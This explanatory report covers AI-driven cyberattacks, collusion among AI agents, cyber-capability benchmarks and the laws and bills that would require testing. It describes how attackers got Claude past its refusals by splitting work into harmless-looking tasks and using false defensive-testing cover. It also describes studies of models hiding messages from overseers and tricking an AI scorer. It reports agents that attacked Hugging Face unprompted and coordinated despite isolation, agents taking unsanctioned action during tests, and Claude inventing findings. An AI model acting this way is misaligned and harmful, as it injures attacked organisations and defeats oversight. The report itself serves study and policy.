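# AI-driven cyberattacks and coordinated harm by AI agents: the evidence, and the laws and bills that would require testing and standards

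## What counts as an AI-driven cyberattack, and what a testing mandate is

An AI-driven cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which an AI system carries out a substantial part of the steps itself, rather than only advising a human. The system is usually an AI agent, which is a model that software connects to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and that takes many steps toward a goal with little human input. Coordinated agent harm is any damage that arises because several agents share information or divide work, whether or not they break into a computer system. Both occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to.

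Lawmakers in the European Union, several US states and Congress have passed or proposed rules that would make AI developers test their models for such abilities, allow outside checks or meet security standards. Understanding these rules takes some vocabulary from computer security and regulation.

### The stages of an intrusion

Break-ins tend to follow the same steps. The attacker first looks for organisations that hold something worth having and finds which of their machines can be reached from the internet. Next the attacker needs a flaw, such as a bug in a program, a badly configured server or an employee who will give away a password. A bug that even the software's maker doesn't know about, and so hasn't fixed, is called a zero-day. The first machine the attacker gets into is seldom the one that matters, so the attacker moves from computer to computer using stolen passwords and ever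 higher permissions, which specialists call lateral movement. A spy finishes by taking data out, while a saboteur or extortionist may also lock or wreck what is there.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK divides the same course of an attack into 15 "tactics", some of which run alongside the others, such as hiding from defenders. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reproduces ATT&CK definitions on its site, so company and government investigators largely use the same terms.

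AI does not help equally at every stage of an attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI to write malware, which is preparation, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which takes place inside a victim's network. The sample includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for cybercrime in general. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to explain by sampling alone.

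The ATT&CK catalogue had no entry, though, for software that lets a model string the stages of an attack together and choose the next move. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a longer version of the study, compares the accounts with a Chinese state-sponsored group that ran a spying campaign through Claude in 2025. The group used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated a medium risk, but it got the maximum score of 100 on the company's risk scale because it had built such software.

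### How much of the work the AI does

At the lowest level of involvement, the AI gives advice. A person asks a chatbot to draft a fraudulent email or write code, then carries out the attack by hand. This is AI-assisted crime, but it is not an AI-driven attack under the definition above.

One level up, the AI does most of the steps under human direction. The standard example is the 2025 spying campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work while people chose the targets and approved key transitions, such as the one from scouting to breaking in. The pattern has since spread. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI executed or orchestrated the attack while humans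 set targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable, so they don't show that most attacks worldwide work this way.

At the highest level, an AI agent breaks into a third party's system as a step toward completing a task a person gave it, though nobody told it to attack anyone. The July 2026 attack was of this kind.

Published scales of autonomy do not quite capture uninstructed attacks. The six levels in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses five, from a model that answers one request at a time to one that plans, acts and learns continuously. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* sorts attacks by whether AI generates material for them, augments them or orchestrates them. All three scales measure how much the machine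 does unaided. Even in Sophos' orchestrated attacks, the human is "a passenger setting the destination", whereas in an uninstructed attack no human told the agent to attack. Whether an agent attacks without instruction is also separate from how skilled it is, since a very capable agent may do exactly what a spy tells it to, while a mediocre one may get into someone else's server without being told to.

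The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent attacks without being instructed to, there may be no such person, which is one reason to regulate how developers test and contain their agents.

There is disagreement about how much weight the upper levels deserve. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recorded no real-world case of a general-purpose AI system conducting a cyberattack from end to end. It attributed this to unreliability over long sequences: systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors without help. Events in July made that finding out of date. Researchers had already been building toward systems with this capability. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 39 of 47 offensive systems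 operated at the survey's level of full autonomy, mostly without human approval, while the 35 defensive systems were far more likely to keep a person in the loop. That count describes how researchers designed their tools, not how often the tools succeed.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws the opposite lesson. It calls fears about autonomous attacks understandable but misplaced, because the urgent problem is AI making familiar methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which reported 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. This is probably right as a description of the typical attack, and Anthropic's 832 accounts support it. It is weaker as a guide to regulation, since a rule about frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, targets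 the rare severe case. Someone who wants fewer ordinary break-ins would focus on software updates and stolen passwords instead.

### Attacks by AI and attacks on AI

"AI attack" can also mean an attack on an AI system. An outsider can query a commercial model enough times to build a rough copy from its answers, slip misleading material into its training data, or plant a malicious software package where a coding agent will fetch and install it. Sophos separates these cases from attacks that use AI. It points out that a headline figure of a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" is meaningless if it counts both a scam email written by a chatbot and a coding agent that installed a compromised package.

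The remedies also differ. Testing whether a model can break into a network shows what an attacker, or the model itself, could do to others, but it shows little about how easily an outsider could hijack an agent running on that model inside a hospital or a bank. Preventing hijacking requires standards for how to build the agent, including which permissions it gets, what it may install and what it must log. The categories overlap, since a hijacked agent can then attack someone else.

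### When several agents act together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, gives the fullest account of what can go wrong among many agents. It describes three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperating would leave them all better off. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that people did not want. The paper also lists seven risk factors that apply across all three, including "emergent agency", where a group shows abilities or goals that no member has alone, and "multi-agent security", which covers the new kinds of attack that large numbers of agents make possible.

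When AI agents cooperate in a cyberattack, it is useful to ask who started the cooperation, and often a person did. In the 2025 spying campaign, according to Anthropic, one layer of the attackers' software broke each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and handed them to separate Claude instances. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others (2024) that measured the effect of such a division of labour. The researchers paired a strong model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few, and gave each the parts of a harmful coding task that it would accept. Together the models succeeded 43% of the time, while either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. Both models are old now, but the result still matters for testing because an examiner who tested each one separately would have passed both.

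Agents can also start cooperating without being asked to, and pricing software has probably already done so. After German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which Hammond and colleagues consider strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. Agents cooperated in far more elaborate ways in the July 2026 attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in.

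The form that most worries safety researchers is collusion against overseers. Many proposals for controlling powerful AI set one model to watch another, and these fail if the models cooperate or if the watched models can pass messages that the watcher cannot read. Motwani and others (2024), whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, asked models to hide a message in innocent-looking text. GPT-4 got its message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, while the much older GPT-2 could not do it. The rate rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Because the researchers told the models to conceal something, the results are evidence that models can do this, but not that they would do it unprompted.

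Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on models' inclination to collude. They trained a model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then had it write film reviews for the highest possible score. The model tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases when told the scorer was another AI, and never when told it was human. The result is suggestive at most, because a single agent tricking its judge is not collusion and the training had supplied the trick.

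Groups of AI agents can cause harm without breaking into a computer. Hammond and colleagues expect them to run personalised fraud on a large scale, adjusting each message to the victim's replies. They also point out that many apparently independent voices might persuade someone whom a single voice would not. Groups of bots already bury social media posts by voting them down together. A law that covers only network intrusions would miss such campaigns.

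### Five instruments and what makes one a mandate

A capability evaluation measures whether a frontier model can do something, such as break into networks. Testers put the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, give it a practice network to attack, and record how far it gets. The result applies to that model with those tools, and poor performance may only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

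An audit checks whether the developer ran the tests it had promised, protected the model from theft and otherwise followed its own safety rules or the law. A developer with lax rules can therefore pass an audit while selling a dangerous model, and a developer can fail for carelessness even if its model is harmless.

A technical standard is a written specification of how to build, test or log something. It might require an agent to keep a record of every command it runs. An incident report is a notice that a developer must send to a government after something dangerous has happened with a model. In a pre-release review, a government or outside body examines a model before the public gets it. The review usually consists of capability evaluations, but it differs from other capability evaluations in its timing and because someone other than the developer sees the results.

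Any of these can be voluntary. A mandate exists only where the law imposes a duty and attaches a penalty or other consequence to failing to meet it. A testing mandate is a duty to run capability evaluations or to let someone else run them. Under some rules a developer could find that its model is dangerous, publish the finding and release the model anyway, while under others a bad result blocks the release. Mandates also differ in whom they cover and which harms they count as catastrophic. Lawmakers variously define a frontier model by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or the model's measured ability.

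An executive order of June 2026 is an example of voluntary testing. Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said at a hearing that President Trump had directed three departments to develop classified benchmarks of AI cyber abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). That amounts to capability evaluation and pre-release review without a mandate for either.

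### How a standard becomes binding

Most technical standards start out voluntary, and they usually become binding in one of three ways. A legislature can write a standard into law, as Congress did in 2008 when it made a voluntary industry standard for toy safety mandatory. The government can also require a standard in its contracts, as it does for US defence contractors that handle sensitive information, who must follow security requirements written by a civilian standards agency. This binds only firms that want the government's money, though that may be enough for a large AI company. Or a regulator with the legal authority can order compliance. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves cybersecurity standards for the electricity grid that an industry body drafts, and utilities that break them face fines.

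### The agencies, and the status of a bill

The standards agency in the defence example is NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. NIST writes standards and does not police companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models by agreement with their developers.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead civilian agency for the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water. It keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix those flaws, but it can mostly only advise private companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the signals intelligence agency, which collects foreign communications. It also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks,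 so it brings both an attacker's knowledge and a good deal of secrecy to model testing.

Several of the strictest testing proposals exist only as bills in Congress. Any member can introduce a bill, and most go no further. A bill becomes law if the House and Senate pass identical text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. A federal statute may also override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption, so a bill's effect on state rules can matter as much as the duties it would create. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and has to be introduced again.

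## The 2025 espionage campaign that ran on Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, which lets the Claude model write and run code by itself. Over the next ten days the company's investigators banned the accounts they found, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In November Anthropic made the case public and said it believed this was the first large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

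The attackers, whom Anthropic labels GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The company confirmed "a handful" of break-ins and did not name the victims.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous abilities, explained why at a December 2025 hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said the group hid behind a sophisticated network of its own, chose targets that Chinese state hackers usually pick, and kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. An impostor could imitate some of this, and Anthropic has not published the technical evidence behind it.

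### How people and agents divided the work

The operators did much of their work before any attack began, building the program that gave harmless-looking tasks to separate Claude instances and tracked the results. The program relied mostly on free, open-source tools that professional security testers also use. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack technique.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators also had to get it to take part. Besides splitting up the work, they spread it over many accounts and claimed to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

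| Phase | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked an organisation and entered it into the program |
| Scouting | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave the initial direction |
| Finding a way in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attack code (1 to 4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Read the findings and approved the break-in (2 to 10 minutes) |
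| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours in the example) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented each step, so that work could resume after a break | Apparently passed lasting access on to other teams |

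A person made critical decisions at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. Guru and colleagues later analysed the same group and found that Claude adjusted its approach when it met internal systems the operators had not anticipated, but that a person directed the final download of the stolen data.

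Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Even when the agents got in, Claude's reports were unreliable. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by listing passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check every result, which used up some of the time the automation saved. A false success can also set back an attack more than an open failure, because later steps build on it. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

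### Why many security researchers doubted the account

Security companies that describe an intrusion usually publish "indicators of compromise", the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders check whether the same attacker has entered their systems. Anthropic published none for this campaign. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission, and a consultant in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the paper "90% Flex 10% Value". Graham told Congress a month later that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. That helped the partners, but nobody else could check Anthropic's account, so the criticism was fair. Anthropic included indicators for several groups in its September 2026 report on misuse.

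It is harder to settle how much Claude did. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, could not believe that attackers get models to do what those models refuse to do for everyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The attackers' use of a false identity and split tasks partly answers this objection. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, describes the operation as a hybrid of human and machine work and suspects that ordinary scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the story plausible but probably overstated. He found some details credible, such as the invented findings and the small number of victims.

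Anthropic has applied its 80 to 90% figure to different quantities. In its full report the figure covers "tactical" work, in its summary the whole campaign, and in Graham's testimony the work that people previously had to do. The company based its estimate on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and measures like these favour a machine that can send several requests a second. The timings in the table give a similar share. Even if Claude took its shortest time and the operators their longest, Claude accounted for about 86% of the minutes. But the timings leave out choosing the targets, building the program and weeding out false results, which may have taken the most skill. It is believable that the AI did 80% of the labour, but these figures don't measure its share of the skilled work.

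Anthropic also made a plain mistake in its summary, which first put the peak at thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The committee chairmen who asked Anthropic to testify described the campaign as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025), which seems about right.

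Some critics went further and questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that leading AI firms wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Anthropic does have an interest, since it sells Claude to defenders, and at the hearing Graham asked Congress to write CAISI's testing into law and to keep advanced chips from China. But LeCun worked for a competitor, and Anthropic's report discussed how often Claude made things up, which a company inventing an advertisement would be unlikely to do.

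Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks were new because the AI largely ran the coordination, and that people who dismissed them as basic had missed the point. The dispute lacked evidence from anyone other than Anthropic until some arrived in 2026.

### What investigators have documented since

In June 2026 the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code and the operators' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes the campaign behind them, in which Chinese attackers used Claude Code together with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and also attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. This evidence came from the attackers' machines, so it does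 not depend on an AI company's account. The AI's documented role was more limited. It helped to rework attack code, find ways past defences and produce fake web pages for stealing passwords.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a hacker who gave an agent far more freedom. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the agent took instructions by chat message, then searched for vulnerable systems, chose among them and attacked without further input. Unit 42 estimated that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting analysis in minutes, but all of its autonomous attacks failed. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three. Unit 42 learned all this only because the agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the operation.

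The attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report were much more successful. Some were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. After breaking into a software provider, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its clients, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14.

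An espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state used AI at every stage of its attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Attackers normally need days or weeks to get around a new detection, so this takes away one of the defenders' main advantages. In a separate case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and ran agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

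A year earlier, the notable case in Anthropic's August 2025 report was a large extortion scheme that used Claude Code, but people still directed it closely. Other investigators have found the same shift. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a system of several agents to steal these credentials. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firms CrowdStrike and Kaspersky have both described Chinese-linked hackers using AI attack platforms.

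Intrusions by both states and criminals in which AI does most of the work are now well documented. The most detailed accounts of successful ones still come from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models. People still chose the targets in nearly all of these intrusions, though not in the July 2026 attack. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the worst compromises it investigated.

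### What testing before release could and could not have caught

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work and was already selling it when the 2025 campaign began. The company knew roughly what such models could do, because its evaluations had shown AI cyber abilities doubling in six months. CAISI tests Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, although Anthropic did not state in its report which version the attackers had used. None of this prevented the misuse, and a higher score on a hacking test would not obviously have kept the model off the market, because the ability to find flaws also makes Claude useful to the people who fix them.

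This is why simple filters don't work well either. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Graham called this one of the key issues in cybersecurity, since a company checking its own network makes the same request as a spy. Anthropic has since tried to separate the two. According to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models now block clearly prohibited activity as it happens, while security professionals can apply for verified access to the more ambiguous uses. Anthropic found none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report running on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The blocking may be working, attackers may have had little access to those models, or the company may have missed something.

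Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign through monitoring after release. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. He said detection took that long because the group used a hidden network, told a false story and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. The attackers still got into a handful of organisations. A law that required only a capability evaluation before release would have done little about this campaign, but a duty to monitor accounts and report incidents would have applied directly. When a congressman asked how much of such misuse the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see, Graham said he did not know. He asked for stronger channels through which developers and the government could share warnings.

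Monitoring also has gaps. The activist who attacked European political organisations ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a paid model, so the traffic appeared to come from the customers. A larger gap is that some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. An attacker can run one on private machines, where the developer can neither monitor its use nor ban anyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes this as an advantage for Chinese state groups, because China's AI industry typically releases its models in this form. Checks on an open-weight model have to be imposed before its release, and the developer may be outside the reach of American or European law.

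## Tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems

To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to let it attack a target, which can be a small puzzle, a piece of real software or an entire practice network. A model that does well against one kind of target may do badly against another.

### What testers score and how much help they give

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI hacking since 2023, has 96 of these tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of them. Of those 70, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 require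 a specialist with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task, and its score is its average success rate. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), or 50 million in some runs.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on real software, which is bigger and messier than puzzles. It uses 41 flaws found in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to do something the program should not allow. The scoring has 16 milestones, the last of which is making the program run whatever code the attacker supplies, and models that reach only some of them earn partial credit. ExploitGym,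 a larger benchmark of 869 flaws, gives no partial credit.

How capable a model appears can depend on the scoring rule. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever getting the browser engine to run the model's code. The same runs would have scored zero under an all-or-nothing rule that gave credit only for running that code.

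In other tests, the model gets no hints. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for their developers, gives the model a goal and current off-the-shelf software or hardware to attack. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, these targets have no planted flaws or predetermined attack route, so the model may have to discover a zero-day.

Testers also remove protections that ordinary customers face. AISI can switch off a developer's filters against dangerous requests, and it gives models access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI later disclosed that in July 2026 agents in such a test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Because testers remove protections, the scores describe a model and not necessarily the product on sale. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model with different safeguards, as Anthropic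 explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### A practice network, worked through

AISI's best-known practice network, or cyber range, is called The Last Ones. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four separate parts. The model starts with some access to the network, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in. Taking control of the whole network from there requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

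AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway through the network. Ten attempts at an average of 22 steps make about 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the other seven.

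An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. At a success rate of three in ten, five independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of at least one complete takeover. This makes the large assumption that nobody notices the failures. Ten attempts are also a small sample. With three successes in ten, the conventional 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

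AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The improvement could be partly luck, but in three of ten attempts the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems, before reaching the industrial equipment the range was built to test. Both versions had the same name, so testing each named model only once could have missed the stronger result.

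CAISI published further results in the summer. The table sets them beside AISI's.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models in the joint test (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

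By then, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range, which left it little room to measure further improvement.

Kimi K3's single success may matter more than the higher scores, because Moonshot cannot cut off an attacker who downloads the model. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Before testing Kimi K3, AISI had estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also cheap. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

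### Mythos Preview and the argument over hype

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a break from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the company considered the model dangerous enough to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model had completed a puzzle at that level before April 2025.

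Some of the evidence from widely used software comes from Mozilla, which worked with Anthropic throughout 2026, using successive Claude models to find flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". As Anthropic's partner, Mozilla is not a neutral judge, but it has to fix the bugs, so it is in a good position to know whether they are real.

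As sceptics pointed out, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's figures for the expert puzzles as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%, so its score changed by more than the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones three times in ten. A second company reaching the same level within weeks undermines the idea that Mythos was unique, but it also makes the ability harder to contain.

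AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of puzzle, in human expert time, that the model solves 80% of the time. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used expert judgement to estimate the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would increase the horizon almost sixfold in a year.

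Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI could not measure how much longer a task the model could complete. The trend is based on few models and few long tasks, but dropping any single model leaves AISI's February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

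### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and judged it the first of its models to reach "Critical" cyber ability. Under the company's safety framework, a model can meet this threshold by finding zero-days and building working exploits for many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI stopped using two of its older hacking tests because models had become too good at them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. Part of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same engine and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

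The company's security experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours it also found a way to gain higher permissions on the operating system. These results are more informative than the benchmark scores, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that had not yet been found.

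Irregular also tested Astra and reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the seven in the top "Elite" group. On attacks with many stages, Astra's average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

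That appears to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but the two may define "hardened" differently, and their test conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra source code, web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. The safest reading is that Astra can break some well-protected software given plenty of time and resources, but that the best-protected systems withstood its attacks in Irregular's tests.

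Anthropic followed in November with Mythos 5.2, the version of its newest model with fewer restrictions on security work. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Memory could inflate these scores as well, since the flaws are already public. An unnamed security firm gave Anthropic better evidence, reporting that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. According to Grinstead, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in Firefox, though Mythos 5.1 was only a couple of months old.

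On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first, but they named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both nevertheless brought forward their own move to those standards, to the first half of 2027. None of the benchmarks described here would have registered these discoveries. AISI's puzzles include cryptography, but their authors already know the answers, and a standard test can hardly include a question whose answer is unknown to every cryptographer.

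### What a high score does not settle

The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders, no software to block them, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a route to the end exists. For these reasons, AISI said that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a foothold, but that AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

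Irregular's results suggest that the difference matters. On its short tasks, Astra succeeded every time at network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 51%. Evasion was the only area where Astra, a much stronger model, made almost no progress, and undefended ranges don't test it.

Some testers have started adding defences to their tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tests models on practice networks where they must also get past security software on the machines they attack. Frontier models completed part of the work, including altering their malicious code until it got past the defences. AISI is building practice networks with active monitoring and incident response. The US government is also having classified benchmarks developed, whose contents outsiders will not be able to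 check.

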